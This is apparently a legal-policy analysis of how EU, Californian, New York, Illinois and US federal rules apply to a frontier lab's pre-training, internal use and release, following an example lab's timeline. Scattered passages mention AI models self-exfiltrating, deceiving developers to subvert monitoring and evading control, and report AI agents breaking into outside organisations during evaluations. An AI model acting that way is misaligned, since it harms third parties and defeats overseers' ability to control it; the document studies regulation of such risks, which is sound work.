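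The security commitment protects the model's parameters, which a thief could copy from any checkpoint. Signatories must plan for insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out, and for outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. They may strengthen their defences in stages as the model becomes more capable. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. The best downloadable models are only months behind the frontier, so the lab's checkpoints could be exempt for a good part of pre-training.

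The AI Office may not receive the results of all this testing until the signatory places the model on the market, when its Model Report is due. Along with the results, the report must give the reasons for proceeding and describe how the company has used the model to develop or test other models. Few other European documents contain information about internal use. For the example lab, that information would arrive about eight months after internal use began.

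| When | What the lab must do | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| By day 14 | Notify the Commission of 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Article 52 (binding) |
| During training | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model, report serious incidents | Article 55 (binding, but the starting date is open to dispute) |
| By day 42 | Approve a risk framework | Code (voluntary) |
| Days 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, if it tests at each doubling | Run lighter evaluations | Code (voluntary) |
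| Before release in month 14 | Complete a full risk assessment and submit the Model Report | Code (voluntary) |

Like the guidelines, the Code is not binding, but companies can use it to show compliance with Article 55. A company that does not sign must show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and the Commission warns that such a company may receive more requests for information. Slaughter and May observe that the codes of practice under the Act seem to go further than the Act in many areas, and that following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If a signatory ignored Measure 4.2, the Commission would presumably have to prove a breach of Article 55 before it could fine the company.

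The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the chapter relevant to this section. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

### Can duties apply to work that the Act excludes?

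Article 2(8) excludes development before market placement from the Act, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models in research and development. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act*, a legal news summary from April 2025, contrasted the Article 2(8) exclusion with the European Commission's view that some duties apply during development. The Commission gives this view in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, where it accepts Article 2(8) "as a general matter" but adds that certain duties concern the development of models "intended for" the market.

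This makes the developer's intention decisive. The guidelines follow the same approach. When the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission required notice within two weeks from every provider that had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to" placing it on the market. Recital 112 also supports this reading. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page describes the notice as valuable because it helps the AI Office anticipate that a model will be placed on the market, which is possible only if the notice arrives beforehand.

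Article 52 does not mention an intention to place a model on the market. It places the duty on a "provider", which Article 3(3) defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. A lab in the middle of pre-training has not yet placed that model on the market. Intentions are also hard to check, and a company can change them or leave them vague. The Commission could look at past conduct, though. A company that has sold all its earlier models in Europe would struggle to convince the Commission that it had no plans to sell the next one there.

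On a stricter reading, no duty applies until the model is on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adopts this reading and treats both the definition and Article 2(8) as excluding earlier work. The lab would then have no duties on day 14. It would still need to keep records, because at release it would have to produce documents about training and testing, but running no tests on day 32 would not breach any duty.

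Under this reading, the words about development and future thresholds still have some effect. For example, they would apply to a provider that already sells a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and plans more training that will take it past 10^25. But recital 112 justifies early notice by pointing to the planning that goes into training a model, and it mentions companies that know the total before training is complete. It would be odd to write this only for models already on sale. This reading also means that a lab that finished training a year before release would miss its two-week deadline before the duty to notify existed.

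Another possible objection is that the Commission's guidelines go beyond the Act. This seems weak for the notice, because the wording about a threshold that "will be met" is in a binding article. It is stronger for continuous risk assessment, because neither recitals nor guidelines can override an article. Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, but the reference to the entire lifecycle comes from the recitals, and only the guidelines place the beginning of that lifecycle at the start of pre-training.

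The Commission's reading is probably the best for the notice, since it gives Article 52 and recital 112 a sensible purpose and leaves most research outside the Act. A fine for failing to test a model during pre-training would be easier to challenge. The practical difference is fairly small for a lab that releases its model in Europe, because the Commission can ask after release how the lab managed risks during development. It matters most for a lab that trains a dangerous model and never releases it in Europe.

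### A lab with no plans for Europe

Suppose the lab decides on day 0 to sell only in the United States. On any of these readings, EU law does not require it to notify the Commission, however large the run, or to test its checkpoints. If the lab changed its mind in month 11, it could notify the Commission then, approve a framework within four weeks and complete a full assessment before the European release in month 14. It would have skipped the early tests without clearly breaking any rule. A company therefore has some reason to leave its European plans undecided until training is over.

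A lab that sells its model only in America can still have duties under EU law. If a Texan start-up builds the model into an app and sells the app in Spain, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market and the lab to be its provider, unless the lab has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the start-up becomes the provider and is responsible for a training run it may know almost nothing about.

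Internal use in Europe could also bring the duties back. In its questions and answers, the Commission read recital 97 to mean that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. If that is right, the lab's model would count as being on the market once engineers in Dublin started working with it, even if the lab never sold anything in Europe. The July 2025 guidelines do not repeat the point. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house.

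### The first months of enforcement

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year after August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when these are not enough. It also describes the duty to notify as arising when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

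The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

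Only the question about theft is clearly relevant to training, because the parameters need protection as soon as they exist. Neither account mentions a training run in progress or a missing notice.

Unreleased models came up more directly in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the Commission's questions to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations, and raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the same report, the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October closely match those she listed in August, so these may be the same requests. Either way, the Commission was prepared to ask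 about behaviour during testing before anyone had settled whether the Act applies to it.

That may depend on which models were involved. If a company was testing a new version of a model it already sells in Europe, the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle would cover the test. A model from a fresh pre-training run would raise the dispute about intention. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU.

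The AI Office would also have trouble discovering a breach during training. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and they have nothing to evaluate if a company sends no notice. The Office has opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and an employee of the company may well be its best source of information about a breach.

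The Act gives the AI Office no express power to stop a training run, even if the Office learned on day 40 that the example lab's model was dangerous. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but on day 40 the lab has nothing on the market to recall. The Commission could try to require measures to reduce the risk and argue that a pause in training is one of them. The lab would reply that its model is still in development and outside the Act.

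## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The example lab is in San Francisco, so it has legal duties even if it never sells anything in Europe. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. SB 53 clearly covers models that stay inside the company, while lawyers still dispute whether the EU AI Act does. But SB 53 mostly requires the company to write down its own safety rules, follow them and report certain facts.

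### Who is a frontier developer

SB 53 applies to a company once it starts training a frontier model. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model, or "initiated the training" of one, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Because intended computation counts, the lab becomes a frontier developer on day 0.

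The law, however, defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, the lab's model becomes a frontier model only on day 40. Most of the duties concern a developer's frontier models, so for the first 40 days a new company could argue that it is a frontier developer without a frontier model. A court might well reject this argument. The words about starting to train a frontier model make sense only if a model can count as one before training ends, and the law calls for courts to interpret it liberally. The dispute matters less because the law requires little during training.

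The heavier duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing can train a model of any size and use it internally for years without becoming a large developer. The revenue test works badly for internal use because such a company has no customers to watch what it does.

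SB 53 has no research exemption. A university that trained a model above the threshold would be a frontier developer, and one with enough revenue could be a large frontier developer. This is hypothetical for now, since pre-training the largest K2 model took about a fiftieth of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

### Duties during training and internal use

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

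- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The risk can come from developing or storing a model as well as from using or releasing it.

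The framework must cover ten subjects, three of which directly concern unreleased models. The developer must describe how it protects unreleased parameters from theft and tampering, and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

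The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads these provisions as requiring a developer to explain, before extensive internal use, what safeguards it has and why it considers them adequate. The statute is somewhat looser. It only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and it sets no test or limit for acceptable risk. It also does not define "extensively", so a lab could treat daily use by 50 researchers as a trial rather than extensive use.

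The developer must then follow the framework it writes. If it promises weekly tests during pre-training, it breaks the law by skipping a week, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises tests only before release can run all 120 days of pre-training without one. This gives a cautious developer a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework later without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

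Once internal use begins, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office might first read about the lab's internal use in month 14.

Only staff with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 lets the Office pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the Legislature or the federal government, but that permission does not cover the summaries. The law also does not give the Office power to order more tests or a pause in response to an alarming summary.

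Whistleblowers could provide an earlier warning. A frontier developer of any size may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. This part of the law refers to foundation models in general, not only those above 10^26 operations. An employee who reports a dangerous checkpoint on day 10 is therefore protected, even if the model does not pass the threshold until day 40. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

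But these whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the training cluster may see just as much and not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects staff who report violations. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

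### Duties at release

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets someone outside the company use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Internal use therefore never counts as deployment, however many employees rely on the model. The definition also excludes giving a model to a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it, so the lab can send its model to outside testers in month 8 without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

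This exception is sensible because a law that penalised outside testing would do harm, but it could cause disputes over early-access programmes. If a lab gives 30 companies its model for two months and asks them to report faults, those companies are evaluating the model but probably also using it for paid work. The lab would have to show that evaluation was the main purpose.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers have to include little more than contact details, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so a company can publish it on the morning of the launch,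 leaving officials no time to read it first.

### Which incidents a developer must report

Incident reporting does not depend on release, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. SB 53 recognises four types of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
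2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

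A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the lab's parameters on day 41 but had not yet injured anyone with them, the lab would not have to report the theft. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, objects that this threshold is very high for a duty so easy to fulfil, and that governments would want to hear of trouble before mass harm occurs. The exclusion of evaluations is easier to defend, because safety teams routinely provoke deception and the state does not need a report on every such test. However, if a model deceives its developer during a test of something else,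 it may be hard to say what the evaluation was "designed to elicit".

### What the legislature removed

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have revealed more about unreleased models. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists the late changes. Lawmakers dropped the requirement to publish assessments of internal use, which left only the confidential summaries. They also limited several types of incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the frameworks to large developers.

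Another California State Assembly analysis, from July 2025, describes a version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. It would also have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The enacted law contains neither requirement. SB 1047, the predecessor that Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further and would have required a safety protocol before training began.

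SB 53's final penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides a reportable incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it, although an employee it punishes for speaking up can sue.

### How far the 10^26 threshold reaches

The 10^26 figure covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that a developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages. If it pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the updated model is a frontier model. The count restarts at zero if the company trains a new model from random parameters.

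If a start-up downloads someone else's model, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and fine-tunes it using little computation, the result appears to be a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But the start-up probably has no duties under SB 53, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computation "the person has used", which here is only the fine-tuning.

The EU guidelines also count the computation used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 mentions neither this computation nor the training of a larger "teacher" model, and the second omission leaves the same gap that Slaughter and May found in the EU rules. SB 53 partly closes that gap because a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations is itself a frontier model. A large developer that keeps such a model for internal use must cover it in its framework and quarterly summaries.

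A larger problem is that some of the best models may not need 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) relays a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training, so adding up computation as California does would not bring these models above the threshold.

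SB 53 applies to a company only if it has trained, or is training, a model above 10^26 operations. Such a company is a frontier developer, but its smaller models need no transparency report and need not be covered by its framework, and the law only "encourages" it to report incidents involving them. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained some models above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that these are the biggest ones, Mythos and Fable.

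Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. The example lab's pre-training and post-training total 3.3 × 10^26 operations. If better methods let it train an equally capable model with 3.5 times less computation, the total would fall to about 9.4 × 10^25. The model would be just as dangerous, but SB 53 would no longer cover it. The EU's presumption of systemic risk would still apply, because its threshold is ten times lower than SB 53's.

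Outsiders also find it hard to tell which models are covered. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it projected about 30 such models if the trend continued. But Kaplan says public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. A regulator that relied on such estimates might think the law covered more models than it does.

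The Legislature expected the definitions to become outdated, so California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can know before training that the law will apply to it and whether outsiders can verify this. The department cannot change the threshold itself, which would require a new law.

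### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

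New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, list several departures from California's law, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. They describe a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, without California's reference to starting to train one. On that description, the act might not reach a first-time developer on day 0. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments also replaced a definition of large developers based on computation with one based on revenue. New York's definition, like California's, therefore now leaves out rich start-ups without sales.

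Large developers in New York must also send the regulator summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) treats this requirement as matching SB 53, but the two laws differ slightly on changing the schedule. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule and inform the state, while a developer in New York needs the regulator's agreement.

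New York's amended law exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The exemption probably changes little, because universities' training runs use far fewer than 10^26 operations. It would matter if a company paid for a very large training run at a university, the kind of partnership that worried critics of the EU's research exemptions. MultiState also reports that the final act doesn't require third-party audits or include whistleblower protections.

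The most important difference may turn out to be the New York regulator's power to make rules. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act, while SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services very little power to add requirements. New York could therefore require more detailed internal-use summaries without new legislation, as long as the rules stayed within the act.

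Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is the first of the three to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether the company complies with its obligations, not whether its models are safe, so a company with a weak framework could pass. But the auditor could discover that a company had skipped the checks it promised for an internal model, which a regulator reading a summary might never notice.

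Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the law creates whistleblower protections and confidential reporting channels. According to Particle News, the bill the legislature passed gave developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in two stages.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
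|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules in the law | Yes | No | Yes |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. This reasoning is convincing for duties that apply at release, but less so for duties that apply to training and internal use, since a company can keep an unreleased model and everyone who works with it in another state.

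*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is somewhat persuasive for training, where a test written into law in 2025 might have been useless a year later. But transparency requires that someone can see the information. When a model is in internal use, the public sees a general framework, and a few officials see a summary written by the company.

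### The first year of SB 53

The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 in releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level but that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before deployment.

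The accusation was possible because OpenAI had published both its framework and its risk rating for the model, so outsiders could compare them. OpenAI might not have published the rating for a model it only used internally, and outsiders could not have made the comparison without it.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. California's emergency services office concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

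*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, takes a more favourable view of SB 53 as a first step. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to manage the risks while making them produce evidence the government can check. Contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's emergency services office, so it reflects the views of people close to the law's operation.

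Even so, Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unsettled, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. It does not provide for inspections, and the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand the full assessment behind a summary. For five years, developers must keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish. These could help the Attorney General in a lawsuit, but the training run would be long over by then.

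From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish an annual, anonymised report on critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. SB 53 does not require a public report on the internal-use summaries, and after a full year outsiders still cannot tell whether those summaries contain serious analysis or only brief reassurances.

### The example lab under the three laws

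Suppose the lab has revenue above $500 million and starts pre-training on 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

| Date | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 (1 January 2027) | The lab is a large frontier developer; it needs a published framework, and safety staff have whistleblower protection | Illinois' whistleblower rules take effect; New York's act may not yet cover the lab |
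| Day 40 (10 February) | The model passes 10^26 operations; the lab does not have to notify anyone | No separate duty to notify at this point under New York's amended act as described above |
| Month 6 (July) | The framework applies to extensive internal use; quarterly summaries begin | New York summaries, if the model operates there |
| Month 12 (January 2028) | Transparency report on or before the release date | New York transparency report; Illinois framework and audit duties begin |

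On day 0, California's law binds the lab more than the other two states' laws do, but what the lab must do during pre-training depends almost entirely on its own framework. The lab has to describe how it protects unreleased parameters and then protect them that way. It must test checkpoints only if it has promised to, so without that promise it can reach day 120 without having looked for any dangerous abilities.

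In month 6 the lab's researchers start using the model every day. If the lab follows the three-month schedule from then on, it sends California its first summary in October and its second in January, around the time of the release. At the K2 Team's pace, the lab could repeat its post-training several times between summaries. If ten of its engineers work in New York, the model is arguably "operating" there, in which case the lab owes New York summaries too.

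No state official could use these laws to make the lab stop on any of the four dates. If the lab had promised in its framework to pause at a certain level of danger and then carried on past it, California's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the penalty applies.

California may change this. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory state standards, with independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". Under these recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors without human input. The Legislature would have to pass most of this into law. Newsom has already signed two bills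 that could supply the testers. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

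## US attempts to regulate a training run before it starts

Newsom recommended in November 2026 that California test models during training, a stage American officials had already tried to regulate. In 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about large training runs they were planning. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties before training began. President Trump later revoked Biden's order, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

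### Biden's reporting order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023). These are large general models that are good at tasks with serious security risks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding software flaws to attack, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the released version had safeguards, so a company could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

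Companies had to keep the government informed about:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

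Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days. The example lab averages about 2.9 × 10^19 operations per second during pre-training. If that is 40% of its cluster's theoretical maximum, the maximum is about 7 × 10^19, which is below the threshold, so the lab would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

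The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued that arms manufacturers would want to build these models into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and how reliable and secure they were. Using the act let Biden issue the order without waiting for Congress. But the provision the department used only allows officials to gather information, including through inspections and sworn testimony, and gave them no power to stop a dangerous training run.

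### The survey and the draft rule

Companies did file reports with the Commerce Department, which sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to those it had identified as developing or planning such models. The department confirmed in its draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) that it collected information this way, but the answers are confidential. It estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. It also noted that the order's computing threshold was higher than the computation used to train virtually every model then in use, so any answers about models above the threshold probably concerned plans more than finished products.

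The draft rule would have replaced this single survey with quarterly reports. A company would have had to email the department about any run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counted as training. The rule had no research exemption, and its definition of a company could include universities and research centres.

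The example lab starts pre-training on 1 January 2027. If it had already planned the run by 15 July 2026, the draft rule would have required it to report the run by that date, 170 days before training starts. The department could then have asked about security and testing while the lab was still preparing its data. The EU's notice, by comparison, is due two weeks after a company knows that its model will pass the threshold.

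In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the use of computing thresholds. The criticism looks stronger now, because the rule would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models unless the department had lowered the threshold, as the order allowed.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the Biden order behind it on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act does not depend on that order, so a later president could presumably send out a similar survey, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering powers in force.

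The nearest federal equivalent today is the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine an advanced model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not require a licence or advance clearance, and Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* confirms that it places no immediate mandatory duties on model builders. Officials decide whether a model qualifies by testing its cyber capabilities, which they cannot do until the model exists. The review comes before a release, so it would not apply to a model that a company kept in-house.

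The Trump administration has gone beyond voluntary measures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That requirement applied to an existing model and did not create a general duty to report training.

### What SB 1047 required before training

The California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds by regulation.

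The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included similar harm from a model that acted with little human oversight. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by highly skilled attackers;
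- be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and all derivatives under its control;
- adopt a written safety and security protocol and make senior staff responsible for following it;
- publish the protocol, with redactions where necessary, and send that version to the state's Attorney General, who could also request the full text;
- take reasonable care to put other appropriate safeguards in place.

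The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. It also had to describe when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. California's legislators were already thinking about automated AI research in 2024, since one clause required the tests to address whether the model could help create another covered model in a way that might cause critical harm.

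SB 1047 required developers to assess and reduce risk, but they did not have to wait for anyone's approval before training. The example lab could have sent its protocol to the Attorney General on 31 December and started training the next morning. Critics who called the bill a licensing scheme would have been wrong about this stage.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters also had duties. If a customer bought enough computation to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's computing resources. The operator might therefore have noticed a developer that ignored the law, unless the developer owned its chips.

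### Internal use under SB 1047

Before using the model for anything other than training, evaluation, or legal compliance, a developer also had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep test records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not use the model for any purpose beyond those three, even internally.

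Using a model to write code for its successor would probably have triggered these duties, because the exception covered only training and evaluating "the covered model", and the successor is a different model. The example lab would then have needed a risk assessment before its researchers began daily work with the model in month 6, and it would have had to send the Attorney General a signed compliance statement within 30 days. A lab might have tried to delay this by calling the first months of internal use "reasonable evaluation", much as it could now claim under SB 53 that its use is not yet extensive.

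SB 1047 also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model's parameters counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for later violations. If the example lab spent $300 million on computing power, its first penalty could have been up to $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked for an injunction, and a judge might have ordered the lab to stop training until it complied.

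### Supporters and opponents

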